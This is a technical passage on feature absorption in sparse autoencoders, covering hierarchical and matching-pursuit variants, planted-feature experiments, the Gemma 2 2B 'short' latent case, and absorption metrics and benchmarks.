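Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, put each level of the hierarchy in a separate autoencoder. They train four JumpReLU autoencoders together, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and each must reconstruct the whole input by itself with about 50 active latents. A latent in a larger autoencoder may have one parent in the next smaller one. An added loss, weighted at 0.01, penalizes the squared difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions. Training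 also randomly swaps some parents for their children, at a rate of 5%, so that either can be used in the reconstruction.

When a broad concept splits into narrower ones, this method treats the split as evidence of a hierarchy to record. One of its trees starts with science and technology, narrows to scientific disciplines, and ends in separate latents for the word "science" and for names such as "biology".

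Neither the added loss nor the swapping changes which code is favored within an autoencoder. Suppose the smaller autoencoder has one "animal" latent and the larger one has two latents assigned to it. For a dog, those two latents write $p$ and $c$ in the separate code, while one of them writes $p + c$ alone in the absorbed code. The sums are equal on every input, so the added loss and the swapping affect both codes equally, but the L0 penalty is still lower for the absorbed one.

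The added loss doesn't remove the child component from the coarse latent either. If the coarse latent's children reconstruct the input exactly, the loss only gives the coarse latent's own reconstruction error 1% more weight, so the lowest-loss decoder vector is again $0.97p + 0.23c$. Users still get a coarse latent that fires on every animal, alongside fine latents with gaps, and a record that they belong together.

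That record depends on finding the right parent. Every 5,000 steps, Luo and colleagues assign each latent to the most similar one in the smaller autoencoder, and leave the 20% with the weakest match unassigned. They normally compare encoder vectors, which absorption distorts. In the running example, the coarse "animal" latent has an encoder similarity of 0.53 with the fine latent for other animals but only 0.23 with the one for dogs, so the dog latent could easily be assigned to a different parent. The dog latent's decoder similarity with the "animal" latent is 0.85. Luo and colleagues report that the choice of measure made little difference to their results on Gemma 2 2B, so the distortion may matter less in practice than the example suggests.

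### One step or two

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how the autoencoder chooses its latents, without storing a tree. The encoder uses an older method called matching pursuit. It picks the latent whose decoder vector has the largest dot product with the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the vector just used. Since parent and child directions also seem to be roughly perpendicular, this looks like a natural way to find the parent first and then the child.

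Matching pursuit takes two steps to reconstruct a dog if the decoder vectors are $p$ and $c$. If they are $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, it selects the merged latent and leaves no residual after one step. A plain animal takes one step in both cases. With the merged latent, the parent latent therefore doesn't fire on dogs, just as under a limit of one active latent.

How much this matters depends on the number of steps. The errors in the next table come from working through the procedure by hand.

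| Child latent's decoder vector | Error on a dog after one step | Error on a dog after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ (separate, $\delta = 0$) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Along $c + 0.41p$ | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Along $c + 0.5p$ | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Along $c + p$ (absorbed, $\delta = 1$) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one step, the error keeps falling as the code moves from separate to absorbed. With two, both codes are perfect and the codes between them are slightly worse, with the error peaking at a $\delta$ of about 0.41. An autoencoder that started near the separate code would then stay there, and one that started past the peak would move on to complete absorption. Absorption is rewarded again when other features also need the steps. In the twelve-feature example, a limit of two steps gives the same expected errors as TopK with $k = 2$, so the absorbed code does better.

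Costa, Fel and colleagues tested matching pursuit and other autoencoders on 20 planted features, made up of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. They varied how similar features on the same level were. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents. Matryoshka autoencoders kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative overlaps, as the hedging arithmetic predicts. Only matching pursuit recovered the structure both between and within levels when similarity within a level was low or moderate, and it too got worse at high similarity. This result is consistent with the two-step calculation but not explained by it, because the absorbed code would have reconstructed parent–child inputs equally well.

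In language models the result was the reverse. *Tree SAE* trained matching pursuit autoencoders on GPT-2 small and found that they reconstructed better than any other method it compared, but showed clearly more absorption and splitting than ordinary TopK autoencoders. Too few steps would produce this combination, because merged latents reconstruct more per step.

A measurement on vision models fits this explanation. Costa, Fel and colleagues found that their autoencoder's decoder vectors overlapped more than those of other autoencoders across the whole dictionary, but less among the latents chosen for any one input. They read this as a sign of hierarchical organization. The vectors $p$ and $p + c$ would give the same pattern, since they have a cosine of 0.71 and their latents never fire together. The researchers meant the method as a tool for studying such structure and do not claim that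 it is a better autoencoder in general. They also note that its greedy choices may not be the best overall.

### Wrong parents and second parents

A method that relies on explicit links can also get them wrong. The worst case for the group penalty is a reversed tree. If "dog" is listed as the parent of "animal", the groups are {dog, animal} and {animal}. Under maximum norms, the penalty for a dog is then $\sqrt{1+\delta^2} + (1-\delta)$, which equals the L1 penalty and so rewards absorption just as much. The penalty for every plain animal is 2 instead of 1.

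A link between unrelated concepts does a different kind of damage, because it can make the parent latent fire on inputs without the parent concept. In the four-feature experiment, for example, feature 2 appears on 5% of inputs, mostly without the parent concept "animal". If a gate let feature 2's latent fire only with the "animal" latent, the autoencoder would miss feature 2 on 3.75% of inputs, for an expected error of 0.0375. It could avoid nearly all of this error by letting the "animal" latent fire very faintly on those inputs, but about 13% of that latent's activations would then have nothing to do with animals. The time latent that fires faintly on political words fits this pattern, but *Tree SAE* found similar pairs in autoencoders without gates, so a wrong link can't be the only cause.

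Even a correct tree omits a parent when a concept has two. For example, "Sunday" implies both "day of the week" and "starts with S", and neither implies the other. Jenatton and colleagues require any two groups to be nested or disjoint, so "Sunday" cannot be placed under both parents. The links in *Tree SAE* and in the forest of Luo and colleagues also allow only one parent per latent.

The parent without a link is still exposed. Suppose the tree puts "Sunday" under "day of the week", and all three features are perpendicular and equally strong. Under maximum norms, letting the "Sunday" latent absorb a share $\delta$ of "starts with S" gives a cost of

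$$2\sqrt{1+\delta^2} + (1 - \delta) .$$

The penalty falls from 3 at the separate code to 2.73 at $\delta = 0.58$. A penalty that counts groups is lowest at complete absorption, which uses two groups instead of three. First-letter tests for absorption may therefore disadvantage any autoencoder that arranges its latents by meaning. A Matryoshka autoencoder doesn't have this limit, because a boundary protects every parent that comes before it.

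## From four features to 256, and to language models

The calculations so far compare codes that an autoencoder could use, but they don't show which code training reaches. With four perpendicular features, training reached the absorbed code. With 256 features in 64 dimensions, it reached neither the absorbed code nor the separate one, even when no feature implied another. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but some latents show both signs that the calculations predict: a gap in one latent and the missing direction in another.

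### 256 features in 64 dimensions

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can recover a dictionary of directions from sparse sums of them. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that these theorems don't cover neural networks, because they require the sets of active features to be well spread and features in a network tend to occur together. One open problem in MAIS, a collection Levine maintains, is how often a trained autoencoder recovers, merges or splits planted features as more of them form parent–child pairs.

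Plascencia ran the experiment that this problem specifies. It uses 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, the second feature can be active only when the first is. Every feature without this restriction is active on one input in 32. The autoencoder has an ordinary ReLU encoder, decoder vectors of length 1 and an L1 penalty, and trains on 262,144 inputs. The full grid has 165 settings, combining eleven fractions of nested pairs, five penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 0.01, and dictionaries of 128, 256 or 512 latents.

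Each of the protocol's 200,000 training steps uses the whole dataset. This is slow, so Plascencia ran only ten of the settings this way, with 20 random starts each. He then ran all 165 settings with ordinary small batches, for another 3,300 fits.

A run counts as recovering the dictionary if every feature has its own latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with that feature. A latent counts as merging two features if its decoder vector lies within 0.05 of a combination of the two, with a weight of at least 0.1 on each, and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 with each feature.

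None of the 3,500 fits recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merged latent. A third of the small-batch fits had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough. The autoencoders still reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly. In the ten settings run according to the protocol, the error was at most about 0.1% of the inputs' squared length. The table shows seven of these settings, with the published densities converted to numbers of active latents.

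| Nested pairs | L1 penalty | Latents | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of 0.90 or more | Active latents per input | Active features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 123 | 8.0 |
| Half | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 122 | 6.1 |
| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 115 | 4.1 |
| Half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 80 | 6.1 |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 115 | 6.1 |
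| Half | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 78 | 6.1 |
| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 120 | 6.1 |

For a typical feature, the most similar latent had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were about 10 to 28 times too dense. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. Doubling the number of training steps in the best 256-latent setting only moved the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Training with small batches reached nearly the same value about 64 times faster. A larger dictionary helped more, but even with 512 latents, only about 4% of features had a latent that met the 0.95 criterion.

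### The two-feature theorem and its limits

A theorem in Levine's research agenda seems to predict something else. According to Plascencia, it proves that for one parent and one child, the best dictionary has one vector along the parent and one along the joint direction, $p + c$ scaled to length 1. These are the decoder vectors of the absorbed code, and the triangle inequality gave the same answer for the running example.

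The theorem assumes exact coding, meaning that each candidate dictionary gets the best possible activations on every input, whether or not an encoder could compute them. With two features this assumption makes no difference, because the encoder vectors of the absorbed code produce those activations. With 256 overlapping features, an encoder that takes one dot product per latent generally can't. The results support Plascencia's claim that theorems about the best dictionary under exact coding need not describe trained autoencoders. Because of the encoder's limits, he doesn't conclude that training missed the minimum of its own loss.

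The results also don't refute the absorption arithmetic. Even with no nested pairs, Plascencia's autoencoder failed to recover the features, whereas the one Chanin and colleagues trained on independent features recovered all four. The arithmetic shows that an autoencoder which could represent a parent and child separately would do better to merge them. Plascencia's autoencoders had no latent that represented a parent, so no such latent could stop firing.

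### Why training found neither code

Plascencia lists several possible reasons, including the crowded setting, the learned encoder and the strict definitions. The definitions are the easiest to check against the arithmetic. Strengths in his data vary between 1 and 2, so absorption should be partial. For a single perpendicular pair, balancing overshoot against the L1 penalty gives a $\delta$ of about 0.53 at the weakest penalty and 0.61 at the strongest. The child latent's cosine with its own feature would then be between 0.85 and 0.89, just low enough to count as a merge. A $\delta$ of up to 0.33 would count as recovery. The cutoffs are therefore about right for the predicted effect, although overlap between random directions would keep some pairs from being counted, and even a small component of a third feature in the decoder vector could exceed the 0.05 limit.

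Looser definitions would not change much, though. With all pairs nested, the median best cosine was 0.47, whereas it would be about 0.9 if every parent had a clean latent and every child an absorbed one.

Crowding is a better explanation. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.125. If a latent's encoder vector points exactly along its feature, that feature contributes between 1 and 2 to the dot product, while the seven or eight others active at the same time add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.5. No threshold cleanly separates the feature's contribution from this interference. In the four-feature experiment, the directions were perpendicular, so there was no interference.

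The best-known recovery theorem, which Levine states for a dictionary that is already known, also doesn't cover features this crowded. For eight active features, it requires the squared length of every combination of 16 directions to be within about 71% of what it would be if the directions were perpendicular. Among 16 random directions in 64 dimensions, some combinations typically have about twice that squared length. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so recovery may still be possible. Plascencia cites an argument that sparse coding can in principle recover features that overlap like this.

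There is fairly direct evidence that the encoder contributes to the failure. With fixed decoder vectors and an L1 penalty, every input has a best code that uses no more latents than there are dimensions, here 64. In the ten settings, the trained encoders used between 75 and 123. Unless several codes tied for best, the encoders were not finding the best code even for their own decoder vectors. Plascencia counts any activation above 0.00000001 as active, so many of these activations may be tiny, but a best code would set the unneeded ones to exactly zero. He lists a comparison with exact coding as a next step, which would show how much of the failure comes from the encoder and how much from the decoder vectors.

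The small dataset may matter too. A child in a nested pair appears on one input in 1,024, so the training set contains only about 256 examples of it, compared with about five million in Chanin and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely, since reconstruction was also good on fresh inputs, but 256 examples, each mixed with several other features, provide little evidence about the child's direction.

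Tang and colleagues proved that the loss has many partial minima, so another possible explanation is that training gets stuck short of the best code. The 20 random starts in each setting ended at very similar losses, so the results are probably not due to a few unlucky starts, but nearly every start could have gotten stuck. All of the runs share one random draw of the 256 directions, so we don't know how much the results depend on that draw.

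### A confound in the nesting results

The fraction of nested pairs had little effect. At a penalty of 0.01, the median best cosine was about the same whether none, a fifth or half of the pairs were nested, and somewhat lower when more were. In the full small-batch grid, the best setting with no nested pairs matched 4.6% of features, and the best setting with all pairs nested matched 4.5%.

Besides making the child imply the parent, nesting had two side effects. It made each child 32 times rarer, as Plascencia points out, because the child's one-in-32 chance of being active applies only when the parent is active. It also reduced the average number of active features from 8.0 to 4.1. Rarer children should be harder to learn, and inputs with fewer active features should be easier to learn from, so the two effects could partly cancel. Rarity alone may explain the drop in the median when all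 pairs are nested, since half of the features are then rare children. Plascencia proposes a control in which all features keep the same frequency.

He also ran the protocol's comparison of nesting fractions only at the strongest penalty, where no setting matched a single feature at the 0.95 level, so an effect of nesting on recovery was unlikely to show up. The small-batch grid makes the result more convincing because it covers the other penalties, but in its settings too, at least 95% of features have no matching latent.

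### A larger planted benchmark

Large numbers of planted features don't always lead to a diffuse phase. The standard dataset of *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. Its 128 trees contain 10,880 of the features. Each parent has four children, only one of which can be active at a time. The benchmark's autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders for language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features.

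This dataset has about five times as many features per dimension as Plascencia's. But interference depends on how many features are active and how close to perpendicular their directions are. If all features are equally strong, the typical interference is about 0.21 of one feature's strength in *SynthSAEBench*, compared with 0.35 in Plascencia's densest setting. The autoencoders also train on 200 million inputs, so even a feature with the lowest base rate, one in 2,000, could appear about 100,000 times.

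Plascencia's setting may be realistic. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that about 225 features are active at a time in its layer 12. The same rough measure then gives 0.31, which is closer to his setting than to the benchmark's. This is only a guide, because a trained model may arrange its directions better than chance.

*SynthSAEBench* trained five kinds of autoencoder at average L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs per value. None recovered every feature. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the planted directions best and had the best latents for detecting features, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed well, partly by fitting the overlap between features instead of the features themselves.

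These scores don't isolate absorption. Hedging lowers them too, and it should be common with four features for every latent. One score compares each decoder vector with its planted feature. In the running example, the child latent in the absorbed code has a cosine of 0.71 with $c$, so the average over the two latents falls from 1 to 0.85. The other score treats each latent as a detector and computes F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's appearances that it catches). Missing one animal in five lowers the parent latent's F1 from 1 to 0.89. But a latent counts as on whenever its activation is above zero, so under partial absorption F1 can stay at 1 even though the decoder vectors are wrong.

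### The latent that misses "short"

In a language model, researchers need a substitute for the planted feature. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because nobody disputes a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates words starting with that letter from other words. They then looked for autoencoder latents aligned with each probe.

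The case of "short" comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B and a *Gemma Scope* autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead.

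The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to "short" as latent 6510 adds to those words. This rules out the explanation that latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short" because the activation contains too little of the S direction.

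To test whether the model uses this part of latent 1085, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma a few words with their first letters, followed by "short", and had it supply the first letter. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the autoencoder did not itself change the model's output. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

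The latent carries other information about the word "short", which could have caused the drop. So they removed the component along the S probe direction from the latent's decoder vector and repeated the experiment. Zeroing the latent then had no significant effect, which means that the removed component had caused the drop.

The cosine of 0.12 is much smaller than the 0.71 of the running example, as the L1 arithmetic predicts when the child is stronger than the parent. If latent 1085 writes a vector five times as long as the parent's contribution, the path through separate latents has length $1 + \sqrt{24}$, or about 5.9, and the direct path has length 5. Absorption then reduces total activation by about 90% of the parent latent's activation. Under an L0 penalty, which *Gemma Scope* used, absorption always reduces the number of active latents by one. The cosine between the parent and child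 decoder vectors would be about 0.2, so a penalty on the squared cosine would be about twelve times smaller than in the running example.

The calculation also predicts that latent 6510 stays off for "short" because its encoder vector contains a negative amount of whatever is specific to that word. Anyone could check this on the published weights.

### Counting absorption

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

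1. Train the linear probe, and use the remaining 20% of words for the test.
2. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the single best latent, and add another as long as it raises the F1 of a classifier built on them by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is off. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
4. On each of these words, estimate the effect of removing each latent. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the second largest by at least 1.0.
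5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The second step keeps ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they report similar results across a range of values: 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 step, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead. The cosine threshold is a weak test by itself, because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions already have a typical cosine of about 0.02. It is mainly used to skip some of the slower removal experiments, and the lead of 1.0 is the stricter test.

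The rate probably underestimates absorption, as they acknowledge. It leaves out partial absorption. It also leaves out words whose missing direction comes from several latents together, because no single latent then contributes clearly more than the others.

The rule for main latents can hide absorption too, in a way they don't discuss. In the running example, the "animal" latent alone has an F1 of 0.89, and adding the "dog" latent raises it to 1. That gain is far above 0.03, so the metric would treat "dog" as a second main latent and report no absorption at all. If a child makes up a share $q$ of its parent's appearances, adding its latent raises F1 by

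$$\frac{q}{2 - q} ,$$

which is above 0.03 when $q$ is more than about 6%. The metric therefore detects absorption only by fairly rare children. That suits the spelling task, where "short" is one of very many words that start with S, but it would give misleading results for a parent with a few common children.

The metric also stops working partway through the model. Up to about layer 17, Gemma 2 2B holds a word's first letter at the word's position. Around layer 18, its attention layers copy the letter to the position where the model produces the answer. In later layers, removing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the latent absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17, although they expect absorption to continue in later layers.

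SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this limit by dropping the removal experiment. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe it, the SAEBench version measures directly how much each latent contributes to the probe direction. With $z_l$ for the latent's activation, $d_l$ for its decoder vector and $d_{\text{probe}}$ for the probe direction, a natural form of this measure, which Chanin and colleagues had suggested, is

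$$\frac{z_l\, d_l \cdot d_{\text{probe}}}{x \cdot d_{\text{probe}}} .$$

This equals 1 for the "dog" latent in the absorbed code, with $p$ as the probe direction. The measure works at every layer and is faster to compute, but it gives no evidence that the model uses the direction.

### Width, sparsity and recall

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in language-model autoencoders, including hundreds from *Gemma Scope*, L1 autoencoders they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders they trained on the Llama model. The absorption rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. It showed no obvious pattern across layers, and it varied widely from letter to letter.

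The effect of dictionary width is consistent with the arithmetic. A child concept can absorb its parent only if it has its own latent, and a wider dictionary gives more of the specific concepts their own latents. Each of these can add another set of inputs on which the parent latent should fire but doesn't.

The effect of L0 is harder to interpret. Absorption was lower at high L0, which fits the prediction that a tighter limit or a stronger penalty should increase absorption wherever the parent's strength varies or the child has exceptions. But the first-letter latents in high-L0 autoencoders had high recall and low precision, meaning that they also fired on many words with other first letters. Latents that fire this often miss few words with their own letter, leaving few misses to count as absorption, so part of the lower rate may come from less selective latents. Latents at low L0 had the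 opposite problem, with high precision and low recall. No autoencoder matched the linear probe's F1 at any L0.

Editing experiments gave similarly uneven results. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another letter, to see whether the model would give the new letter. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, where it did fairly well on average, but some words changed completely and others didn't change at all. Absorption would produce this mixture, because switching off the main S latent does nothing to a word whose S direction comes from another latent. However, they didn't test whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

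### Scores by architecture

Absorption scores depend on the model, layer, dictionary size and version of the metric, so comparisons between autoencoders are safest within one study. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka autoencoders had 7% of BatchTopK's absorption on Gemma 2 2B and 15% on Llama 3 8B, while OrtSAE had a little under half on both models. On GPT-2 small, *Tree SAE* found less absorption in tree and Matryoshka autoencoders than in TopK ones, and more in matching pursuit ones. It compared the TopK, Matryoshka and tree autoencoders at the same four L0 levels, from 32 to 80. The matching pursuit autoencoders had only an upper limit on active latents, so their L0 wasn't matched exactly.

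The order largely agrees with the arithmetic. The methods with nested reconstruction have the lowest scores, and OrtSAE, with its squared-cosine penalty, falls between them and the plain autoencoders. On GPT-2, matching pursuit reconstructs well but has high absorption, similar to its results on *SynthSAEBench*, where the features are known.

*SynthSAEBench* reports that SAEBench scores vary substantially between training runs of the same method. This variation might explain a difference of a few hundredths, but it probably doesn't explain the difference on Gemma between 0.220 for BatchTopK and 0.015 for Matryoshka.

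One way to test a benchmark is to apply it to autoencoders whose quality is already known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with 35 autoencoders trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data, a perfect one built from the planted features, and three deliberately broken ones, two with random weights and one with a shuffled decoder. A reliable score should at least rank the perfect autoencoder above the broken ones.

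A low absorption score also doesn't rule out hedging, because hedging leaves no gaps in the parent latent's firing to count. This matters most for Matryoshka autoencoders, because their nested loss rewards hedging. They also reconstruct less well at the same L0, so matching sparsity doesn't make the comparison equal in other respects.

### Whose features?

Nobody planted a "starts with S" feature in Gemma, so the gap in latent 6510 need not be an error. The model might represent "short" as two features, $p$ for the letter and $c$ for the word. Or it might have a single direction $w$ for "short" that points partly the same way as the directions for other S words. If $w = p + c$, the activations are identical. Because "short" always starts with S, no set of inputs can distinguish the two descriptions, just as none could distinguish the two codes for dogs.

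Levine raises the same doubt about sparse autoencoders in general. They may recover the features a network uses, or merely impose new coordinates that make its activations easier to describe. An absorption score can't distinguish between these possibilities. If the autoencoder has recovered the model's own features, latent 1085 is a faithful copy of one of them, and the gap in latent 6510 reflects how the model stores words.

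In the removal experiments, the component of latent 1085 that mattered for the answer lay along the direction that separates S words in general. Later layers therefore seem to read the first letter of "short" from a direction it shares with other S words. The experiments don't establish whether earlier layers also write that direction as a separate feature. One could test this by looking for a component in those layers that adds the same vector for every word starting with S.

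Someone who only needs a detector doesn't have to settle which description of the model is correct. Either way, the linear probe detects that "short" starts with S and latent 6510 doesn't.
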